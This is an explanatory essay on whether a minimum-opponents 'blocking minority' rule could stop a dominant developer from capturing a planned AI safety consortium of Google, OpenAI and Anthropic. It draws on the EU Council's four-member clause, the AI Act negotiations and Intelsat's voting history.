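# Blocking minorities as a safeguard against a dominant developer in an AI safety consortium

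## What an AI safety consortium is and how one developer could capture it

An AI safety consortium is a body in which competing AI developers jointly set safety standards for their models. Its members are rarely equals, and one with far more money, computing power or technical skill than the rest may be able to push through standards that the others reject, or block standards that they want. Governments that share institutions face the same problem. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, the treaties address it partly by requiring that a blocking minority, a group of opponents large enough to stop a proposal, include at least four states, however large they are. There appears to be no published proposal to apply this rule to a consortium of AI companies, so any lesson drawn from the European experience is an inference from precedent.

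### Why rivals would write a safety standard together

A safety standard for AI models is a written rule about what a developer must do to find and limit the harm its models could cause. Much of the work so far concerns testing before release. The *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes one such test, built by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, some with micrographs and photographs, measure how well a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. A standard would add obligations to the test by specifying which models must be tested, who runs the test, how long before release, and what score calls for extra safeguards.

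Standards can also cover what happens after a release, such as how soon a developer must report damage caused by its model, and to whom. Because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's claims about its own tests, a standard can specify who qualifies as an independent auditor.

Companies have several reasons to write these rules jointly. Careful testing takes time and money, and a developer that tests alone may fall behind one that does not, whereas a common rule delays everyone equally. The people who know how to test the newest models mostly work for the firms that build them. Funding is another reason. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, argued in July 2026 that funding for a testing body would "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

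Companies need not be the ones who write standards for advanced AI. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) found "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise, when, and by whom. At least one more open route already exists. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute invited government, academia, civil society and industry to join a consensus-based effort on managing the risks of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, ANSI, 2026). In a consortium, by contrast, the developers choose who takes part, so the distribution of power among them matters a great deal.

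### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now setting up a consortium of this kind. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. They took the idea from Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relayed the tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, from the same story but noted that her outlet had not verified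 it.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese journalist 李, describes the Authority's proposed work in more detail. The Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write the rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have so far made voluntarily. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that the Center has the resources to keep up.

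The three companies first sought a public-private body under federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. Washington was also in talks with AI firms over the summer about voluntary standards for releasing new models, as Stan (2026) reported in July in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. To explain why the order stalled, Stan points to a lack of support inside the Trump administration, while 李 adds the public opposition of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. By the end of the summer the draft was effectively dead, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

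FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that can correct it. Without a federal partner, the Authority would start with nobody above it, so it would have to rely more on its own decision-making rules to keep a strong member from capturing it.

Those rules are the least known part of the plan, since the September accounts leave open who may join and on what terms. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, will probably escape the first round of evaluations, but the standards could reach them later if their models become capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models count, so a vote on those benchmarks would also decide which competitors bear the cost of evaluation. Some people in the industry already fear a new barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the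 dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel". Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times that the disagreement "is over who writes them, who gets to participate".

The people being considered for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include some from outside the three companies, such as former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list, and it is unclear whether any of them would have a vote.

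None of these accounts describes a voting rule, including how many votes each founder would have, whether later members would have the same number, or what share of votes would be needed to adopt a standard. As of early December 2026, nothing published since September is known to provide these details. The companies may have agreed on a rule privately, or they may not have discussed one yet.

### The Frontier Model Forum

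The founders have worked together since 2023, when they and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that identifies good practice, supports research and shares safety information among its members and with others. Amazon and Meta have joined since. Each of the six firms has one representative on the operating board, which oversees an executive director. Members' fees fund the Forum, which does not lobby.

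The Frontier Model Forum admits only firms that meet the criteria in its *Membership*. A firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publish guidelines for evaluating their risks and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so which firms are eligible changes as the technology advances.

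The Forum mostly produces advice. Its staff and members have written papers on how to classify safety tests and how much of the results to publish, and a May 2025 brief on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. In March 2025 the member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also manages a safety research fund, which awarded more than $5.2 million to eleven recipients in November 2025. The Forum's operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million.

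The Forum's description of its governance covers the make-up of the board but not how the board votes. This omission does limited harm, because companies can ignore the Forum's briefs. It would matter more in the Authority if models had to meet the Authority's standards before they could be sold. This is uncertain, because the founders have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

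### Imposing and vetoing

Capture means that one or a few members steer a shared body to serve themselves instead of its stated purpose. A member can do this through votes either by imposing a standard, which means getting it adopted against the will of most other members, or by using a veto, which is the power to stop a decision alone.

In a hypothetical consortium of seven developers, votes are proportional to revenue. The largest developer, Alder, holds 55 per cent of the votes, and the other six share the remaining 45. A proposal passes if it receives more than half the votes. Alder proposes a standard requiring every developer to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge on a testing platform that Alder sells. All six smaller firms vote against it because the fee, though trivial for Alder, would be a serious burden for them. Alder's votes alone are enough to impose the standard.

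Now suppose the founders had set the adoption threshold, the share of votes that a proposal needs, at 75 per cent. Alder could no longer pass a proposal alone, but it would still have a veto. Say the six others propose giving outside testers thirty days with each new model before its release. Alder plans to release a model in a fortnight, so it votes no. All six others vote yes, but the proposal fails because they have only 45 per cent of the votes.

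A developer can hold either power without having captured the consortium. If the six smaller firms had wanted to scrap biological testing, Alder's veto would have served the consortium's purpose. A large developer can also gain by imposing a standard that is stricter than safety requires, so long as the expense falls hardest on its rivals. This is close to what Gomez and other critics suspect of the Authority's founders. The damage from a veto is usually harder to notice, because the old rules, or the lack of any, continue.

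### Whether any developer is dominant

A dominant developer is a member whose revenue, computing power or technical lead far exceeds that of most other members. On current figures, the obvious candidate is Anthropic. It has filed to sell shares to the public, so its accounts are public. The filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That covers the first six months of 2026, and compares with $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The third quarter alone brought in $17.0 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By November, Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, had reached $81 billion (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

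OpenAI's equivalent figure in October was $50 billion, which makes Anthropic look more than 60 per cent larger. Most of that gap comes from different accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic may record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion on Anthropic's method. That reduces Anthropic's lead to about 16 per cent, some of which may reflect growth in the month between the two figures. A consortium that weighted votes by revenue would first have to choose an accounting method, and its members would know in advance whom each method favoured.

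The two companies are just as close on other measures. Parekh (2026) calls them "neck and neck" in *AI*, a newsletter comparison from late November. Parekh reports the same score for their best models, valuations of about $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion, and commitments to buy computing power of $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. These commitments are for future spending, so they are a poor guide to what each company can run today. No comparison of installed computing power or market share was found that would settle how close the companies are.

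The revenue ranking also changes fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic's share was about $9 billion, which leaves roughly $21 billion for OpenAI, more than twice as much. By the end of July Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion, and OpenAI was at a little over $40 billion in August. Even allowing for the difference in accounting, votes fixed by January revenue would have favoured the company with less revenue by the summer.

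Google's position in AI is harder to judge. Its total revenue is a bad measure because most of its income comes from advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, also has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, as Ehsan notes. Members who vote together, for example because one has invested in another, form a bloc. Nothing published shows that Google and Anthropic would vote together in the Authority, but if they did, their bloc would include two of its three founders.

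On the available figures, none of the three founders dominates the other two. But if the Authority admits firms of Cohere's size, each founder will be far larger than most other members, and the consortium will have several dominant developers at once. One founder could also outgrow the other two, given how much the revenue figures changed in seven months.

A voting rule for such a body has to work in all of these cases. It must also avoid deadlock, where no proposal can gather enough support to pass, because a consortium can't protect anyone without adopting standards. Is there a voting threshold that prevents any single developer from imposing or vetoing standards but still allows standards to pass?

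## How the European Union's blocking minority works

The voting rule that the Council of the European Union has used since November 2014 is one possible safeguard against a dominant member. The Council has one member for each of the 27 EU states and adopts most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. About 80 per cent of EU legislation passes by qualified majority, according to the Council's guide *Qualified majority*. A qualified majority is a voting threshold that is higher than half or combines several conditions. In the Council, the states in favour must be numerous enough and represent enough of the EU's population, with an exception when very few states object.

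### What the treaty requires

Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, needs the votes of at least 55 per cent of the Council's members. With 27 members, that means 15 states, which is also the minimum the treaty names. Those states must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

Each condition stops a different group from imposing laws on the rest. According to the official 2026 population figures in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), the five largest states (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland) have 66 per cent of the population. They meet the population condition alone but still need ten more states. The other 22 states easily meet the 55 per cent condition but have only 34 per cent of the population, so they can't pass anything without some of the large states.

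The same conditions determine who can block a proposal. Any 13 states can block it, because only 14 are left to vote in favour. The 13 smallest states could do this with less than 10 per cent of the population. A smaller group can block if its states contain more than 35 per cent of the population, because the remaining states then have less than the required 65 per cent.

Article 16 adds that a blocking minority must include at least four members, "failing which the qualified majority shall be deemed attained". If fewer than four states oppose a proposal, it passes whatever their population. This is a minimum-opponents rule, under which a proposal passes unless at least a set number of members oppose it, however large those opponents are.

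The 65 per cent condition lets populous states block a proposal, and the four-member clause restricts that power. The two are easy to confuse because people use the phrase "blocking minority" when discussing both.

Suppose Germany, France and Italy vote against a proposal and every other state votes for it. The three contain 46.8 per cent of the population, which leaves the 24 supporters with 53.2 per cent, below the required 65 per cent. The proposal would fail under the population condition alone, but it passes because only three states oppose it. If Malta, with 0.13 per cent of the population, also votes against it, the proposal fails. Three large states that already agree therefore need only one ally, of any size, to satisfy the clause.

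No state has nearly enough people to block alone. Germany has 18.5 per cent of the population, and Germany and France together have 33.6 per cent, just short of the threshold. The clause therefore currently affects only groups of exactly three. Alder, the hypothetical developer, has 55 per cent of its consortium's votes, so a four-member clause there would take away a veto that one member held by itself, which the Council has never needed its clause to do.

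### Abstentions and special cases

Both conditions count only votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The fourth opponent can therefore abstain, which may suit a government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to oppose it in public. When a decision requires unanimity, as on foreign policy or the EU's long-term budget, any state can block it by voting against it, but not by abstaining, as the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?* explains. A consortium that borrowed the four-member clause would have to decide whether to count an abstention as a vote against, which could matter if small developers were reluctant to vote openly against a company that supplied their computing power.

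The threshold is higher when a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. Article 238 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) then requires the support of 72 per cent of the members, or 20 of 27, representing the same 65 per cent of the population. Any eight states can therefore block a proposal, whatever their population. The article does not repeat the rule that a blocking minority must include at least four members, so on its wording three states with more than 35 per cent of the population could also block.

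Some votes involve only some of the states, such as those that use the euro. If the proposal comes from the Commission, the 55 and 65 per cent conditions apply to the participating states and their combined population. A fixed minimum of four opponents could make blocking almost impossible in a small group. The treaty instead requires the smallest number of members that could together represent more than 35 per cent of the participating population, plus one.

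For all 27 states, the formula gives a minimum of four, one more than the three needed to pass 35 per cent. Among the euro countries the minimum is three, because Germany and France together have about 42 per cent of the population. In Alder's consortium it would be two, because Alder passes 35 per cent alone. A formula like this seems safer than a fixed number for a body whose membership is likely to change, though the EU wrote it for states and nobody appears to have tried it on companies.

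### How many results the clause could change

Twenty-seven states can divide into supporters and opponents in 2^27 ways, or 134,217,728. On the 2026 population figures, the clause changes the result in exactly 20 of them. No pair of states passes 35 per cent, and these are the sets of three that do:

| Two of the three states | Possible third state | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania, Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal, Sweden, Greece, Hungary, Austria or Bulgaria | 13 |
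| Germany and Italy | Spain, Poland, Romania or Netherlands | 4 |
| France and Italy | Spain or Poland | 2 |
| Germany and Spain | Poland | 1 |

Germany belongs to 18 of the 20 sets, so the clause restrains Germany more than any other country. A small change in population can alter the count. If Denmark had about 205,000 more people, it would form a twenty-first set with Germany and France. The Council updates its population figures every January, which is often enough for countries but might not be for AI companies, given that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within a few months of 2026.

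There were fewer such sets when the United Kingdom was a member. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) lists ten, using 2014 population figures. Germany and France then had 29 per cent of the EU's population and needed a partner at least as large as Poland, whereas now a partner the size of Bulgaria is enough.

In *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, Kurz and Napel (2015) calculated the clause's effect in the Union of 28 states. Without it, 30,340,708 combinations of supporters could pass a proposal, and the clause added ten more. They wrote that, at first sight, it should have "only symbolic influence" on the distribution of power.

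They checked this with power indices, which estimate how much each member's vote matters. On the Banzhaf index, which treats every combination of votes as equally likely, the absolute changes for all 28 states added up to about one part in a million. The Shapley-Shubik index gives more weight to combinations in which nearly everyone is on the same side, and there the absolute changes added up to 0.00537. The states' shares of power sum to one, so gains equal losses, and about 0.27 per cent of the total moved from the six largest states to the other 22.

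A fourth measure in the comparison, the nucleolus, changed much more, with changes adding up to 0.167. It comes from bargaining theory and divides a prize so that the least satisfied coalition is as satisfied as possible. The clause may therefore matter more in negotiations than a count of winning combinations suggests.

These measures don't account for which states tend to agree. Germany, France and Italy count as one combination among millions, no more likely than any other three states, although they are close allies with similar industries to protect. The 20 sets probably occur more often than their share of the combinations implies. No one appears to have published a count of the votes that the clause decided.

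A consortium could not reproduce the Council's rule by giving each member a fixed number of votes and letting opponents block a proposal when their combined votes exceed a limit. Under that rule, Germany, France and Italy cannot block a proposal together, and neither can Spain, Poland, Romania, the Netherlands and Belgium, which have only 30 per cent of the population. If the same eight states regroup, Germany, Spain, Romania and Belgium can block with 36 per cent of the population, and France, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands can block with 41 per cent. With fixed votes, the eight states' total would have to be at most twice the limit for neither group to block in the first arrangement, but more than twice the limit for both groups to block in the second.

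Mathematicians measure a voting rule's complexity by its dimension, the smallest number of weighted votes that would give the same results if a proposal had to win all of them. Without the four-member clause, the Council's rule would have a dimension of at most two. Kurz and Napel proved that the dimension is at least seven, and Ley and Merkert have now shown that it is exactly eight for the 2014 populations, the highest known for a major political institution. *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system* (Chen, Cheung and Ng, 2019) also attributes the complexity to the blocking-minority clause. The rule is still simple to use because it only requires counting the opponents.

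### From weighted votes to population

Before November 2014, each state had a fixed number of votes. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, from a digital archive on European integration, lists them from 1958 onwards. The six founding states shared 17 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12, so the three largest states could impose a law on the other three. One large state could block a proposal with the help of Belgium or the Netherlands.

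Luxembourg's one vote could never change the outcome under the 12-vote threshold. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so their votes for a proposal totaled either at least 12, which was already enough, or at most ten, which one more vote could not raise to 12. A small member of a consortium with weighted votes could end up in the same position without noticing.

As the Union grew, blocking took more states. Two were enough until 1986, and three from then until 2004. By 2007 there were 345 votes, and 91 were enough to block. The four largest states had 29 votes each, so three of them had 87, four too few. This part of the rule therefore already required, in effect, at least four states to block.

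Under the EU's earlier voting rules, any member state could also ask for a check that the states supporting a proposal represented at least 62 per cent of the EU's population. If they did not, the proposal failed, no matter how few states opposed it. Germany, France and the United Kingdom together had 41.6 per cent of the population on the 2014 figures, so the three could have blocked a proposal by asking for this check.

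The old voting weights favoured smaller countries. In 2014 Germany had about 81 million people and 29 votes, which was about 16 per cent of the population and 8 per cent of the votes. Spain, with 47 million people, and Poland, with 38 million, each had 27 votes. Malta had three votes for 425,000 people.

The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, replaced these weights with the present conditions in what looks like a trade between large and small states. Large states gained a condition that counted their people in full, which nearly doubled Germany's weight in that part of the rule, while small states gained one under which Malta counts as much as Germany. The four-member clause limited the large states' gain. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* describes the clause's purpose as preventing "a very small number of the most populous Member States"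 from stopping a decision.

Spain and Poland gave up a lot of voting weight relative to Germany, which they had almost equalled before. The transition softened this loss, since the new rule did not take effect until November 2014 and any state could still ask for a vote under the old weights until March 2017.

### When a minority is nearly large enough to block

States that lose the power to block decisions may still want a way to slow them down. In 1994 the Union was about to admit Austria, Finland and Sweden, which would raise the number of votes needed to block from 23 to 26. Under the Ioannina compromise, named after the Greek town where ministers agreed it, a group with 23 votes could no longer stop a decision, but the Council promised to do all it could, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that satisfied the group.

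The Lisbon negotiators revived this idea in a decision set out in EUR-Lex's *Declaration on Article 9 C(4) of the Treaty on European Union* (2007). From November 2014 to March 2017, opponents could demand further discussion if they had three quarters of either the population or the number of states needed to block. Since April 2017 they have needed only 55 per cent. Blocking by population takes just over 35 per cent of the EU's population, so states with about 19.25 per cent can now demand further discussion. Blocking by number takes 13 states, so eight can demand it.

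Germany falls just short of 19.25 per cent, but would reach it with a partner as large as Croatia. Germany, France and Italy could easily use the mechanism together, even though the four-member clause prevents them from blocking a law. When members use it, the Council must "do all in its power" to address their concerns, and its president must try to broaden the agreement. The decision sets no fixed length for these discussions, but they must end within a reasonable time and respect any legal deadlines that already apply. The adoption threshold doesn't change, so a president who fails to win over the opponents can still call a vote, and the Council can pass the law without their support.

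Member states protected the mechanism from easy repeal. Before ministers examine any draft that would weaken the decision, Protocol 9 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires national leaders to discuss the draft in the European Council. The leaders act by consensus, so a single leader can hold up the change.

### The AI Act, 2023–2024

France, Germany and Italy, three of the EU's largest states, had a reason to seek a fourth to form a blocking minority over the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In November 2023 the three agreed a joint position on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), while the European Parliament wanted binding rules. Sources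 told Foo, a Reuters journalist, that the developers Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied their governments.

GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* cited Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, for the view that the three "can form a blocking minority". Their combined population was large enough, but they were one state short.

Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 8 December. It would require all general-purpose models to meet transparency rules and place further obligations on the most powerful. A week later Poland joined France, Germany and Italy in refusing to sign off on the deal until there was a final text, as Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023) reported. On the 2026 figures the four have 55 per cent of the EU's population, so they could have blocked the law, but asking to read the text first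 did not mean they would vote against it.

Belgium, which chaired the Council's meetings from January, presented the final text on 24 January 2024 and resisted requests for major changes. Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions* reports that France led the attempts to reopen the text and that Germany also wanted to revisit the rules on general-purpose AI. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or even reject the deal. In *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024), EDRi, a digital rights group that wanted stronger protections, describes an attempt by France and Germany to form a blocking minority.

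Austria was probably the most likely fourth state by then. The law firm Pinsent Masons cited a Politico report that Austria and Italy also favoured lighter rules for general-purpose models. IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* listed Austria with France, Germany and Italy among the governments with reservations. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* noted that four dissenting countries could derail the law. These reports don't show that Austria agreed to block the law, or even that France asked it to.

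Austria's formal objections were instead about data protection and exceptions that let the police use invasive technology such as remote biometric identification. States that want different changes to a law can still block it together, but such a group is fragile because a concession that satisfies one member may do nothing for another.

In Germany's coalition government, the Social Democrats and Greens supported the deal, while the Free Democrats, whose minister Volker Wissing ran the digital ministry, resisted it. Other countries were waiting for Germany to decide, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). On 30 January Wissing announced that Germany would support the law, saying he had secured improvements for small and medium-sized companies. The threat of a blocking minority then "lessened considerably", according to Mangin's *Germany announces support for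 agreement on AI Act*. Italy, which held the G7 presidency and wanted to avoid a public fight over AI, also decided not to oppose the text.

On 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the AI Act, with France the last to give way. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported few late changes to the text, but France obtained regular updates of the threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk, and a reference to business secrets in the law's preamble. The ambassadors' vote only indicated how their ministers would vote. The ministers approved the law unanimously in May, according to European Newsroom's *EU first in the world to tackle artificial intelligence with landmark regulation*.

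It is hard to tell how much the four-member clause contributed to this outcome. While Germany, France and Italy stood together, they had enough people to block the law, and only the clause prevented them from doing so. If the ambassadors had voted then, France would have needed a fourth government to vote against the law or abstain. But they voted after Germany had changed sides, largely because of an argument within its own coalition. France, Italy and Austria together have only 30 per cent of the EU's population, so by February they could not have blocked the law even without the clause.

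## The case for a coalition threshold

A coalition threshold is any rule that requires a member to find a set number of allies before it can adopt or block a decision. The Council's four-member clause is a partial example, because it restrains only blocking. A safety consortium could let a dominant developer keep influence in proportion to its size, but require it to find allies both to impose a standard and to stop one.

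### Why size should count without being enough

Each of the simplest voting rules gives some developer a reason to stay out. If every developer has one vote, Alder's six small rivals can pass rules that burden Alder most, because it has the most models and customers. Alder might then refuse to join. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its overview is an informal note that took about twenty hours and relied heavily on conversations with language models, so its generalisations are a rough guide.

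If votes are allocated by size alone, Alder decides everything, and the six other members have little reason to join. The usual remedy is a higher adoption threshold. The legal scholars Posner and Sykes, whose work the overview summarises, point out that a higher threshold slows decisions but reduces the number of members the majority can exploit. It is not enough against a dominant member, because Alder kept its veto when its consortium chose a threshold of 75 per cent.

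The best argument for requiring allies is that it tests a member's motives without anyone having to judge them. Alder wants every developer to use the testing platform it sells. To win over even two of the firms that would pay for it, Alder might have to cut the fee or accept other platforms, which would bring the standard closer to what safety requires. The same test applies when Alder wants to block a proposal. If it opposes thirty days of outside testing only because it has a release planned, few others will share its objection. But if the testers' computers are so insecure that someone could steal the models, Alder will find allies easily because every developer has a reason to vote no.

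This test works only when the members' private interests differ. Seven developers that would all save money under a weak standard can easily form a coalition for it, so the rule protects members from one another better than it protects the public.

### Intelsat under American control

The closest precedent is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its 1964 founding agreement listed 19 countries, each with one investor, usually a post office or national telephone company. The American investor was COMSAT, a private company that Congress created in 1962. COMSAT also managed the satellites for the whole group.

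Each investor had votes in proportion to its share of the costs, and negotiators based these shares on forecasts of telephone traffic. HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's printing of the treaty, gives the United States 61.0 per cent. Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and Canada had 3.75. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, but the listed shares add up to 100 only with the treaty's figure.

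The governing committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so COMSAT, the largest member, could decide them alone. For fourteen listed matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points, which at first meant a total of 73.5 per cent. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the technical standards for ground stations.

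No single ally could supply 12.5 points, and only two pairs of investors could, Britain with France and Britain with West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had brought into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, had 8.5 points between them and needed at least four more from European members.

After sixty days without a decision, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some choices of satellite, budget items, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies had exactly that many, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. Britain, with 8.4, had just too few to complete the majority by itself. The Europeans could also vote separately, as Britain had insisted.

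The treaty made no such reduction for ground-station standards. If the committee failed to agree on general standards, it could still approve stations one at a time. A safety consortium could copy this arrangement by letting its staff assess individual models while members argued about the general rule. That would, however, move much of the power from the members to the staff.

The rules made it easier for COMSAT to block a proposal than for the other investors. COMSAT could veto any of the listed matters alone, because everyone else together had only 39 per cent. If COMSAT supported a proposal, the other investors needed more than 26.5 points to stop it before the sixty days had passed, which took at least five of them.

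New members could not easily erode this position, because the treaty limited the combined original shares of all later entrants to 17 per cent and reduced everyone else's in proportion. The founders would therefore always keep at least 83 per cent of their votes. For the United States the floor was about 50.6 per cent, close to the 50.5 in Forethought's report. A starting share of 60.1 per cent would have put the floor at 49.9, too low to guarantee a majority. At 50.6 per cent, COMSAT would keep its veto and could still decide ordinary matters alone, provided that other members with a total of at least 8.5 points attended the meeting.

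### The rules of 1973

The interim agreement had a fixed purpose and provided for a successor, and negotiations on that successor began in 1969. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973 and gave the main decisions to a Board of Governors. The Board had about twenty seats for the larger investors, or groups of them, and up to five more for regional groups of small ones. Each member's votes now depended on its actual use of the satellites for public telecommunications, mostly international.

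Article IX limited every governor to 40 per cent of the votes and shared any excess equally among the others. If one member of a Board of 25 accounted for 52 per cent of the use, its governor would lose 12 percentage points and each of the other 24 would gain half a point. The smallest members would gain most in proportion, since half a point would raise a 1 per cent share to 1.5 but a 10 per cent share only to 10.5.

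The Board still had to seek unanimity. If it failed, a proposal on a substantive question could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it, and they had at least two-thirds of the total votes; or
- all the governors except three voted for it, whatever their share of the votes.

The second way created a minimum-opponents rule. If only three governors withheld their support, all the rest were enough to pass the proposal, even if those three had most of the votes. Opponents therefore needed a fourth governor. They also had to stop the proposal from passing the first way, which usually meant having more than a third of the votes, so that the supporters had less than two-thirds. (If all but three governors opposed a proposal, it failed regardless of their votes, because it had fewer than four supporters.)

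A blocking minority thus normally required at least four governors with more than a third of the votes. The EU's rule has the same structure but requires a slightly higher share. Under both rules, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The United States lost its veto because a proposal could pass with the support of all but three governors, even if the United States opposed it. The 40 per cent cap alone would not have removed the veto, since 40 per cent of the votes is enough to block any proposal under a plain two-thirds rule. To adopt a proposal by weight of votes, the United States now needed at least three other governors with about 27 points between them, up from two allies with 12.5.

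Similar provisions prevented some ways of getting around the vote. The Board could meet if all but three governors attended, so the United States could not stop a decision by staying away. Governors decided procedural questions by simple majority, with one vote each. If they disagreed about whether a question was procedural, the chairman decided, but two-thirds of the governors present could overrule the chairman, again with one vote each. A consortium would need a rule like this, because a developer that lost its power over standards could otherwise argue that a decision to postpone one was merely procedural.

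### Why the United States gave up its veto

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for the last part of the negotiations, discussed the concession in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). He said COMSAT's managers expected American use of the system to grow more slowly than everyone else's, so the American share of the votes would fall anyway. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks opened and 79 when they ended, and most wanted an international organisation instead of an American one.

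The negotiators had hoped to finish in a single conference, but the talks took 27 months. The breakthrough was a compromise that Japan and Australia proposed in 1970. COMSAT's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat. Fourteen years later, Washburn, who had helped write the agreement, thought it had worked "remarkably well" and said that nobody had asked to amend it.

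The United States had also already got much of what it wanted. In the early 1960s it hoped for a quick success in the space race and for influence in developing countries, and imposing a system on others would have undermined both aims. It needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. As Forethought explains, American officials cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and would accept less control later in return for a fast agreement. The European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they took the best terms they could get and a promise to renegotiate.

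The United States could also leave some of its business outside Intelsat. Members that wanted separate satellites had to submit their plans to Intelsat, which would judge whether the plans would cause it significant economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations. Washburn noted that the United States could go ahead against Intelsat's advice without being expelled. By 1985 American regulators had approved private competitors. A dominant member may find it easier to give up a veto over a shared body if that body cannot stop it from acting alone, but a safety standard that the largest developer could ignore would be of little use.

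An AI developer might make a similar trade if it expected its lead to shrink. Anthropic may not expect this, because its revenue grew so fast in 2026. Forethought similarly notes that the United States would be less willing to accept weaker influence later if its dominance in AI was growing.

### What Intelsat's record can show

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously under the interim rules, according to Forethought's report. According to Forethought's later overview, which cites Codding's *The Future of Satellite Communications*, the committee settled most matters without a vote. The need for allies did not paralyse Intelsat, which launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached all the inhabited continents by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

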